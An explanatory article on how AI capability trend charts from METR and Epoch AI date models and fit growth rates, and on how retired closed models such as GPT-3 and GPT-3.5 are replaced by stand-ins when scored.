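# Release dates in AI capability trends: how models are dated, and what happens when one model stands in for another

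## What a capability trend chart plots and where the date enters

A capability trend chart plots AI models' scores on some set of tests against their release dates. Each point is one model, and the chart's makers assign its release date by whatever rule they follow. Readers commonly take the slope of a line fitted through the points as the pace of AI progress.

Two organisations publish the charts that come up most often. METR, a research non-profit, plots the length of tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the AI industry, plots an index built from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development from the computer scientist Yoshua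 Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR set out its method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering and machine learning. The short ones, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One of the long ones, writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, they estimated the length instead.

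Then the models took the same tasks. Each ran inside a scaffold, a program that lets a model use tools and act over many steps, and made about eight attempts per task. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Since models fail more often as tasks get longer, the researchers could fit a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results:

p(success) = σ( (log h − log t) × β_agent )

Here t is the length of the task in human working time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each model, the fit estimates β_agent, the steepness of the curve, and h, the time horizon. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the time horizon is the task length at which the model's fitted chance of success is 50%.

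GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes by Nguyen and Fithian's estimate, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a software engineer 4 minutes. How quickly its chances change on shorter or longer tasks depends on the steepness of the curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If the ratio is five, a model with a 4-minute horizon would have an 80% chance on tasks of 48 seconds and, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a 20% chance on tasks of 20 minutes.

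A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, not how long a model can run unattended. A model with an even chance of success at a given task length can still succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at around a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

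Equal steps up the chart also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data using a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI, and the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### From the points to a growth rate

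Next, each model needs a date. Kwa and colleagues used the day the developer first publicly announced the model, though other charts use other events. The model is plotted at its release date even though METR's evaluation takes at least a week or two and may start well after the release.

These charts usually include only frontier models, meaning those that scored highest, or near the highest, when they were released. Including a small, cheap model released last month would pull the line down, though its score isn't evidence of the limit of what AI can do. The 2025 paper measured 12 frontier models and 4 just behind the frontier.

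The trend itself is an ordinary straight-line regression on the logarithm of the horizon:

log(horizon) = α + β × release date

The intercept α sets the height of the line, and β sets its slope. This β is a different quantity from β_agent. A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and METR chose it because it fitted models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve or a straight line through the raw horizons.

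Suppose the logarithms are natural ones and the dates are in days. Over d days the line rises by βd, so the horizon grows by a factor of e^(βd). Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / β

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That corresponds to a β of about 0.0033 per day. At 1.76 doublings a year (365/207), the horizon grew about 3.4-fold each year.

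The two ends of their data give nearly the same doubling time without any regression. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3 one of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or 11.7 doublings. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and opened o3 to the public in April 2025, about 2,250 days later. Dividing the days between those dates by the number of doublings gives 193 days per doubling, a little under the fitted figure because o3 lies above the line.

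METR is more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. If a task suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long. If this error multiplies all the horizons by the same factor, it raises α but does not change the slope β.

### The rates METR has published

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time for horizons at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), replacing the earlier figure of seven months. At the new rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

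The 2025 paper already warned that the trend might have sped up since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with 228 tasks, found a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Part of the difference came from the change in tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 had been 165 days. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

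By May 2026 the strongest models had also become too capable for that suite to measure well, and METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Because the tasks changed so much, the increase from 89 days in January to 3.6 months (about 110 days) does not show that progress slowed.

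Articles also quote doubling times without the charts they came from. Newsroom America says the doubling time in METR's original plot is four months, but the March 2025 paper gives seven. A doubling time is hard to interpret without its task suite and starting year.

The last step is to extend the line. Kwa and colleagues did so to estimate when models would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours), and got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a shorter-range forecast made on January 14, 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At the long-run rate of a little under two doublings a year, the record at the end of 2026 would be somewhat below 20 hours, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a possible speed-up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half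 months after Opus 4.5, was measured at about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra still judged the forecast much too conservative.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon depends on one suite of tasks, which can become too easy for newer models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale. A model doesn't need results on all of them, but it needs at least four to receive a score. Epoch AI infers how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other from models that have results on more than one, much as one could compare two exams using the students who sat both. Each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve, with a difficulty and a steepness, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks.

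The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and designed the scale so that ten points should mean the same amount of progress anywhere on it. An ECI trend is therefore a line fitted to the raw scores, without taking logarithms, and its slope is in points per year. The slope is informative only when compared with the slope over another period. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

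The ECI's breadth has two drawbacks. Its scores have no familiar unit, whereas a time horizon is in minutes and hours, which anyone can picture. And because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, new results can slightly change the score of an old model that nobody has retested.

### Why the horizontal axis is a calendar

A chart of AI progress can plot capability against training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model, instead of against dates. Compute is closer to a cause of progress. Such a chart would show how much capability models reach with a given amount of compute, and would separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. A chart against time combines these effects with those of better data and anything else that improved in the meantime, so it shows how fast capability rose but not why.

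Compute is often secret, though. OpenAI did not disclose the figure for GPT-4, and outsiders have to estimate it for many leading models. Announcement dates are public. Charts also use dates because most people who consult them want a forecast. A government deciding when a rule must take effect has to know the year in which models might do a month's work unaided. It could use a trend in compute to predict only how large the training run would have to be, and would then need a second forecast of when someone would pay for one.

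The drawback of using calendar dates is that a model's date, once assigned, can remain fixed permanently, but its score exists only if someone was able to run the model. That depends on how the developer distributes it. An open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are free to download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model again years later. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service.

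Developers also sell successive versions of a closed model under one name. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version. METR's January 2026 results, for example, list the GPT-4 snapshots dated March 14 and November 6, 2023 separately, as GPT-4 0314 and GPT-4 1106. Their time horizons were almost equal on the new task suite, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, but had been 5.4 and 8.5 minutes on the old one.

Developers eventually withdraw closed models from service, and outsiders can then no longer test them. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others had been withdrawn. When a model is withdrawn, a chart's makers can keep the old score, drop the model, or test a similar model in its place, as Kwa and colleagues did for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

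### Dates as exact numbers

The confidence interval of 166 to 240 days in the 2025 paper reflects uncertainty in the scores on the vertical axis, but not in the release dates. It comes from 10,000 recalculations, each using a new random sample of task families, tasks and runs but the same release dates. Ordinary regression assumes that the dates are exact and that all the scatter around the line comes from the scores.

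Later analyses have added to the uncertainty in the scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, observed that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or a guess. Including this uncertainty in the calculation widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14% and changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation.

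Nguyen and Fithian rebuilt the method for estimating horizons but took each AI model's release date as given. They write that the dates are "used nowhere in the model", meaning their statistical model, which estimates horizons from successes, failures and human times. The dates only determine where the finished estimates go on the plot. This is right for estimating a horizon, since the day an AI model is announced has no effect on whether it can fix a bug. But the growth rate, β, is the change in log horizon per day, so errors in the dates directly affect it. An interval that comes from resampling tasks and runs doesn't account for those errors.

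## Which event counts as the release

Most models have several dates that could count as the release, and this causes more error than writing down the wrong day. A developer finishes training a model, lets its own staff use it, announces it, gives a few outsiders access, opens it to customers in stages and sometimes publishes the weights. OpenAI announced its o3 model 117 days before the public could use it. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons now double about every 110 days, so the choice between those two dates moves o3 on the chart by more than one doubling time.

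### The events that could date a model

The table lists the events in their usual order.

| Event | Who can observe it | How precisely | What it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | The developer's staff, and outsiders if the developer tells them | Often only to the month | Existence of the capability |
| First internal use | The developer's staff | Developers rarely give a date | Existence of the capability, and its use by the developer |
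| Announcement or paper | Anyone | To the day | Public knowledge of the capability |
| Restricted release | The selected users | To the day for them, roughly for others | Access for a few |
| First public access | Anyone who can sign up or pay | To the day, but it can differ between products | Access for many |
| General availability | Anyone | To the day, if the developer declares it | Access without a waiting list |
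| Publication of weights | Anyone | To the day | Access that the developer cannot withdraw |

Several of these events can happen on the same day. Meta announced Llama 2 and published its weights on July 18, 2023, so a chart would show the same release date using either event. A closed model has no date for the publication of its weights.

Training usually has no definite end. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse dangerous requests. They save versions along the way, called checkpoints, and the version they sell may come months after the first one with roughly the same abilities. Outside testers sometimes receive an earlier checkpoint than the one released. METR, for example, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model.

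Internal use leaves even less public evidence. Epoch AI reports its own test results only for models it can run, so it has none for PaLM and Gopher, two large language models that Google and DeepMind deployed only internally.

When a release is restricted, outsiders can usually date the access programme but not when participants gained access. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), dated December 20, invited safety researchers to apply to use the company's forthcoming models, and applications closed on January 10, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*. Outsiders cannot tell from either date when the first successful applicant ran a model.

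General availability is also hard to date, because developers open a model to different customers at different times. OpenAI (2025) released o3 to subscribers on three paid ChatGPT plans on April 16, 2025. Business and university customers on two other plans got it a week later. Software developers could use it through OpenAI's API, the interface by which other programs send requests to a model, but some had to verify their organisations first. Users of the free plan got only a smaller model, o4-mini. The date o3 became generally available therefore depends on how the term is defined.

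The day of the first independent measurement would be a poor choice of release date for charts because it depends on how busy the evaluators are, although it does have a score attached. METR added o3 to its page of time horizons on the day of the public release, GPT-5.4 after 36 days and Gemini 3 Pro after 77. Since an evaluation takes a week or more, METR must have started testing o3 before the public could use it.

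### Five models and their dates

The next table gives the main dates for five OpenAI models. Its last column follows the list in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a reanalysis of data from METR's public repository.

| Model | Earlier event | Later event | Days apart | Event that METR's date matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Announcement, February 14, 2019 | Full weights, November 5, 2019 | 264 | Announcement |
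| GPT-3 | Paper, May 28, 2020 | Restricted release, June 11, 2020 | 14 | Paper |
| GPT-3 | Paper, May 28, 2020 | End of the waiting list, November 18, 2021 | 539 | Paper |
| GPT-3.5 | First models in the API, March 15, 2022 | ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | 260 | First models in the API |
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Announcement and first public access, March 14, 2023 | 195 to 225 | Announcement and first public access |
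| o3 | Announcement, December 20, 2024 | First public access, April 16, 2025 | 117 | First public access |

GPT-2's dates are far apart because OpenAI held the model back. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February but withheld the trained model over concerns about malicious use, releasing a much smaller version. Two intermediate sizes followed in May and August. The largest came out on November 5, as The Next Web reported in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI acknowledged that larger language models had been available since August. A chart that dated GPT-2 by the release of its full weights would therefore show a model that was at the frontier in February only after larger ones had overtaken it.

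GPT-3's release date depends on what counts as "public". OpenAI gave selected users access to its API two weeks after the paper, but it kept a waiting list for almost eighteen months. The delay from paper to release is almost zero if measured to the first outside users, but the longest in the table if measured to open sign-up.

OpenAI added text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 to its API in March 2022 but did not call them GPT-3.5 until later that year. Programmers could therefore use the capability in March, while most other people first used it in November through ChatGPT, which ran on a related model that had been trained further.

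GPT-4 is the only one of the five models whose end of training is in the table. OpenAI disclosed the month training ended when it released the model, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. It announced GPT-4 and first gave the public access on the same day, so the two usual rules give the same date, and a reader cannot tell from the chart that the capability was already more than half a year old. Developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-4 in the API. OpenAI opened that access to all paying API customers on July 6, 2023, 114 days after the release.

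OpenAI presented o3 on the last day of a twelve-day series of product announcements, under the heading "o3 preview & call for safety researchers". Fortune (2024) reported that only safety researchers could get access, by applying, and that OpenAI had not confirmed a public release date. But o3's scores were made public the same day by ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes puzzle benchmarks on which people do well and AI models do badly. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 had solved 75.7% of the puzzles in a partly secret test set within ARC Prize's limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

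In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that the company would no longer release o3 as a separate product. He reversed that decision at the start of April, according to Engadget's report *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models are all about 'thinking with images'*, and OpenAI released the model two weeks later.

The o3 released in April was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize listed the differences in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), citing OpenAI for most of them. Unlike the text-only preview, the released model also accepted images. OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and products, and did not offer customers as much computing per question as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the data in the puzzle benchmark, but had not trained the released model directly on that data. On the same test set, the released o3 scored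 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

So the same product name referred to different systems at the two events, 117 days apart. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the drop came from the model itself and how much from the smaller computing budget or the lack of direct training on the puzzles.

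### Written rules and the dates in the data

Kwa and colleagues give METR's written rule, which defines a model's release date as the day the developer "first publicly announced" it. Read literally, that rule would date o3 to December 20, 2024, but the list that Ge and colleagues drew from METR's repository dates it to April 16, 2025.

The same thing happened with o1, the model before o3. OpenAI published o1's benchmark scores on September 12, 2024, but released only an early version, o1-preview, that day. In the list, o1-preview has the September date, and o1 has December 5, the day it became available in ChatGPT.

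If METR meant the day of first public access and worded its rule loosely, that still wouldn't explain its oldest dates. GPT-2 has the date of the announcement at which OpenAI withheld the full model, and GPT-3 has the date of its paper, when no outsider could apply to use it. Using first public access would explain the dates for o3 and o1, and it makes no difference for the many models that a developer announces and opens on the same day.

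A third reading seems to fit all of these dates, which is that the release date is the day the developer announced the particular version that METR's score represents. The version of o3 that METR tested was new in April, so it was also first announced in April. On this reading METR has kept to its rule, but readers can see this only if they know that the December and April models differ. Readers who think of o3 as one model will see an early date for GPT-2 and a late one for o3, which lengthens the span between the two and makes growth look slightly slower.

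Epoch AI's two data sets treat dates differently. Its AI model database covers 3,731 models, many of them known mainly from research papers, and has a single date column. Epoch AI defines the entry as "The publication, announcement, or release date of the model", without ranking the three. If only the month is known, Epoch AI enters the 15th, which can be wrong by up to 16 days. If only the year is known, it enters July 1, which can be wrong by about six months. These errors hardly matter in a chart that covers decades. They would matter in a two-year trend, but developers announce frontier models on known days, so the fill-in rules should rarely affect those models.

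The database has a field for how the public can use a model. Its categories run from downloadable weights, with or without restrictions on use, through API access and use only in a hosted product, to unreleased. The field has no date of its own, so a user can learn that a model has open weights but not whether the weights came out on the date in the date column or, as with GPT-2, nine months later.

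In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the release date also helps define what counts as one model. When a model has several scores on the same benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest. It combines scores this way only for models with the same name and release day, so two versions of GPT-4o from different days remain separate points. The latest fit covers 264 models and leaves out those from before 2023 because there is too little data, so the awkward cases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 do not arise.

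Eleven models appear in both Ge and colleagues' list and a table of index scores from Epoch AI. Nine have the same date in both, including o3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The dates differ for o1 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

- For o1, the METR-based list has December 5, 2024 and Epoch AI has December 17. OpenAI opened the model in ChatGPT on the first date and in its API on the second.
- For GPT-4 Turbo, the METR-based list has November 6, 2023, and Epoch AI has January 25, 2024, which is 80 days later. OpenAI released a newer preview of GPT-4 Turbo on that January day, so the entry may combine the name of one version with the date of the next.

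xAI's Grok 3 follows the same pattern as o1. xAI presented it in February 2025 and opened it to subscribers immediately, but the index dates it to April 9, when xAI opened the API. Evaluators need the API to put thousands of test questions to a model, so the index dates for these two models mark when systematic testing became practical.

ARC Prize distinguished the two versions of o3 by name rather than by date. It reported the December model as o3-preview and the April model as o3, each with its own scores, and added a note to the December article saying that the released version was different. A trend chart could also plot the two versions as separate points, but it would need a score for each, and METR has published a time horizon only for the released o3.

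Other analysts tend to reuse the dates a chart's maker assigns. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and dates and found that growth had passed its fastest point on June 6, 2025. That is a very exact date to get from data in which the horizons are uncertain and o3, one of the last few points, could reasonably be dated 117 days earlier. Kinniment and colleagues' later estimate of the doubling time shows no sign of such a slowdown.

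### Arguments for each date

Announcement dates are useful mainly because almost every model has one, even models that outsiders never got to use, and anyone can check them. An announcement also usually comes closer to the end of training than public access does, because a developer can talk about a model before it has finished safety tests or found enough chips to serve customers. GPT-2 is the best example. OpenAI had the full model and showed what it could do in February 2019, but waited until November to release it for reasons unrelated to how capable it was.

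Announcements can also change what other people do, even if they can't use the model. In its six-month follow-up on GPT-2, OpenAI noted that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, GROVER, and had also not released the large versions. The announcement date is therefore the right one for working out when the world could have known about a capability, for instance to judge how much warning a government had.

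An announcement commits a developer to very little. For about two months in early 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3, Altman's stated plan was not to release it as a separate product. The model OpenAI eventually released was different from the one it had announced. If METR had plotted the released o3's score at December 20, 2024, its chart would have shown a level of performance on a day when, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no model with that exact behaviour existed. Developers also choose when to announce and which results to show, so a developer that wanted to look ahead of its rivals could announce earlier.

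The preview scored higher than the released o3 on one puzzle benchmark, but it had been trained directly on that benchmark and had a huge computing budget. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would have done on software tasks that take a person an hour or two, which is what METR's score for o3 describes. This weakens one possible defense of the December date, that the preview was the stronger model and so the earlier date would not overstate what existed at the time.

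Access dates avoid this mismatch, since the score and the date belong to the same model. Outsiders can also repeat the test, at least until the developer withdraws the model. For many practical questions, such as when AI will affect jobs or crime, the natural date to use is the day people could start using a model, because employers can't hand work to a model that only safety researchers may use, and most criminals can't misuse it. If the model's weights are downloadable, the developer can't take the capability back after that day.

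An access date depends on decisions that have little to do with capability. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because it feared misuse, GPT-4 because of testing, and o3 because its product plans changed. If developers become more cautious and hold models for longer, a capability trend based on access dates will slow even if their research does not. Some models have no public access date, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which METR lists although Anthropic opened it only to selected users.

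Release delays matter more when the trend covers a shorter period. Over the six years from GPT-2 to o3, a few months' delay to one model in the middle changes the trend little, and delays to different models partly cancel out. The same delay matters far more in a trend fitted only to models since 2024. Delays also cancel out only if they vary at random, so if they grow steadily longer, adding more models won't help.

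Many readers use these charts to judge how fast AI research is advancing. For them the end of training would be the best date, because it comes before the delays for safety tests, marketing and chip supply. Using it would move GPT-4 from March 2023 to August 2022, about five months after the first GPT-3.5 models reached the API. The release dates suggest that the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took OpenAI a year.

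That comparison is unfair, though, because it uses the end of training for one model and public access for the other. It illustrates the main objection to end-of-training dates, which is that outsiders have them for too few models to draw a chart. Epoch AI's database records how long training took for 558 of its 3,731 models, or 15%, and has no column for when training ended. It lists 1,728 hours (72 days) for one version of Llama 2, but nobody can work out from that how long after training Meta released the model.

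Even if developers disclosed every date, it could still be unclear when a model reached its measured capability. OpenAI had adjusted GPT-4 for months after August 2022 before outsiders tested it in 2023, and its scores may partly reflect that work. Only OpenAI could test the August checkpoint, which would be necessary to date the capability properly. A developer could publish such scores along with the dates, but both would then be self-reported.

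To estimate when a capability will first exist inside a developer, forecasters have to start from public dates and subtract an estimated release lag. If a trend in access dates predicts a public model with a one-month time horizon in July 2028, a lag like GPT-4's would mean the developer finishes training that model around December 2027. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed lag, and developers have never disclosed the actual lag for most of the models on METR's chart.

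## Models that can no longer be tested, and the models that stand in for them

When a chart's makers change their tasks, they need to rescore every old model, but by then some closed models are no longer available. METR could not test GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 even for its first chart, in 2025. It used similar models that were still available as stand-ins and plotted their scores at the original models' release dates.

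### Why closed models disappear, and how soon

Keeping an old model in service uses chips that could run a newer one. *GPT-4 API general availability*, published on July 6, 2023, announced that OpenAI would retire the GPT-3 family. The company wanted to make better use of its computing capacity and to invest in its newer chat interface, which by then handled 97% of GPT use through the API. Customers had six months to switch to newer models before OpenAI shut the old ones down on January 4, 2024.

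OpenAI has since made six months its minimum notice for retiring a generally available model, unless it must act faster for safety or compliance reasons. For a model it labels a preview, the notice can be as short as two weeks.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) recomputes Siddiqui's earlier census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The sample is small and doesn't cover every retirement. It also includes planned dates, which can change. For example, Google moved the end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro from October 16 to October 20, 2026.

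The next table shows how long each of six well-known models was available. The end dates for OpenAI's models come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retirements, and the end date for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Ku and Siddiqui.

| Model | Release date | End of access through the developer's API | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | March 14, 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 36.4 |
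| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | July 28, 2025 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | July 14, 2025 | 4.5 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 16.1 |

OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.5 only 46 days after releasing it. Some subscribers could keep using it in ChatGPT until June 2026, but that was little help to evaluators, who work through the API.

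A closed model can also be gone from one service and still available on another, because cloud companies resell many closed models and their end dates can differ from the developer's. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku on its own services on February 19, 2026, while Google Cloud set later end dates for both. As Ku and Siddiqui point out, the census doesn't record when each service first offered a model, so its median doesn't measure how long a customer of one particular cloud could use a typical model.

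METR introduced task suites in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, about ten months apart. At that pace, a model that stays in service for 16.4 months will be available for the introduction of at most two suites.

### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on METR's chart

Kwa and colleagues began with models from 2023 and 2024, which gave them too few points and too short a span for a reliable trend. To extend the trend back to 2019, they wrote 66 small tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, since older models failed nearly everything longer. They could still run GPT-2, whose weights are public, but not the original GPT-3 (davinci in OpenAI's API) or the two models they counted as GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002.

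They tested davinci-002 in place of GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of GPT-3.5. Despite its similar name, davinci-002 is a later model than text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 and belongs to a different line.

| Point on the chart | Stand-in model | Date on the chart | Stand-in's own release | Success on the short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | davinci-002 | May 28, 2020 | August 22, 2023 | 65% |
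| GPT-3.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | March 15, 2022 | September 2023 | 95% |

GPT-2 succeeded on 40% of the same tasks. Some of them are multiple-choice questions with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and the fitted curve doesn't account for this. Kwa and colleagues judged that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the effect is too small to matter.

On the main set of longer tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours, davinci-002 scored zero and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 1%. Part of the difficulty was formatting: the scaffold required commands in a particular syntax, and in one transcript davinci-002 kept getting it wrong even after a reminder. The fitted horizons were 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5.

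The GPT-3 stand-in, davinci-002, also affected how METR scored GPT-2. GPT-2 can't process enough text at once to work with the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all the longer tasks, arguing that the far more capable davinci-002 had also scored zero. The original GPT-3 might have had trouble with the scaffold too, because it could process only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once, compared with 16,384 for davinci-002. But davinci-002 failed the longer tasks anyway, so its higher limit can't have inflated GPT-3's score on them.

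In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues explain that they plotted the scores at the original models' dates because the stand-ins are the closest available models, "which OpenAI advertises as having equivalent performance".

### What OpenAI said about its replacements

In its July 2023 notice, OpenAI listed the old models beside their replacements, but it gave no benchmark scores for either and did not state that they performed equally well. It came closest when it called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct "a drop-in replacement in the Completions API", the old interface in which a program sends some text and the model continues it. A drop-in replacement accepts the same requests, so customers' software keeps working, but it can still perform better or worse than the old model.

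OpenAI also wrote that it had trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct "similarly to text-davinci-003", which is not one of the two originals. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022, eight months after text-davinci-002, and trained it with reinforcement learning, which it had not used for the earlier model. METR's GPT-3.5 point is therefore dated to March 2022 but comes from a model whose closest known match was released that November.

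OpenAI's list of replacements suggests that they did not all perform the same as the models they replaced. OpenAI named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for eight models, ranging from text-ada-001, at $0.40 per million tokens, to text-davinci-003, at $20, and one model cannot be equivalent to all eight. It also replaced both davinci, which had 175 billion parameters, or weights, and curie, which had 6.7 billion, with davinci-002. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on Microsoft's cloud.

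OpenAI's later recommendations show even more plainly that a replacement is a suggestion about what to buy next. For the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, OpenAI recommended GPT-5, whose time horizon on METR's January 2026 suite is 214 minutes, 61 times the snapshot's 3.5 minutes. For o1-preview it recommended o3, whose horizon is about six times as long. OpenAI also changes its recommendations. In August 2026 it was directing users of GPT-5 and o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November to GPT-6.1 Sol. One of METR's originals, code-davinci-002, appears twice in the list of retirements. One entry has a shutdown date of January 2024 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement. The other has a shutdown date of March 2023 and GPT-4o, which did not exist until 2024.

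METR's assumption is more reasonable for davinci-002 than these examples suggest. From January 4, 2024, OpenAI automatically redirected requests for davinci to davinci-002, which it would be unlikely to do if the new model were clearly worse for most of its customers. OpenAI's documentation page *davinci-002* describes the model and a smaller one as "made to be replacements for our original GPT-3 base models".

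But the two models differ in ways that could affect a score. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for davinci-002, a tenth of davinci's price, and Microsoft's *davinci-002* calls it "a smaller, faster model". A smaller model might do worse. However, davinci-002 might also do better, because its training data runs to September 2021, more than a year after the date at which METR plots it, and developers had learned a good deal about training by 2023. These facts don't show which effect is larger.

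### Measured comparisons

Scores for both an original model and its stand-in on the same test would show how closely the two match, but very few exist. *Tell, don't show* (2023) compared davinci with davinci-002, but only to check that a finding carried over to the new model. The experiment tested whether stating facts in a model's fine-tuning data, the examples used for its further training, shifts its later predictions. Over four runs of each model, the average effect was 0.69 for davinci and 0.46 for davinci-002 in one version of the experiment, and 0.78 and 0.35 in the other. *Tell, don't show* concludes that davinci-002 "qualitatively behaves similarly". The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for that, although davinci-002's average was a third lower in the first version and more than half lower in the second. In any case, the experiment measured how a model generalises from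 its training data, which is a poor guide to whether it can pick out a shell script from four files.

For GPT-3.5, the only description is a general one in *SMARTCAL* (2024), a paper on how language models use tools. The paper describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as better at following instructions than the text-davinci series, but gives no scores. This fits OpenAI's statement about the model's training.

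Researchers can run an open-weight model and its successor under the same conditions to measure how much they differ. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) compared two generations of Meta's models, LLaMA and Llama 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the version with 7 billion parameters rose from 25.1% to 41.0%. The largest versions were closer, at 60.1% and 67.8%. On WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest Llama 2 scored 38.2%, lower than the largest LLaMA's 42.2%. So even within one family, a newer model can be worse at some tasks, and a stand-in that matches the original on one test may not match it on another.

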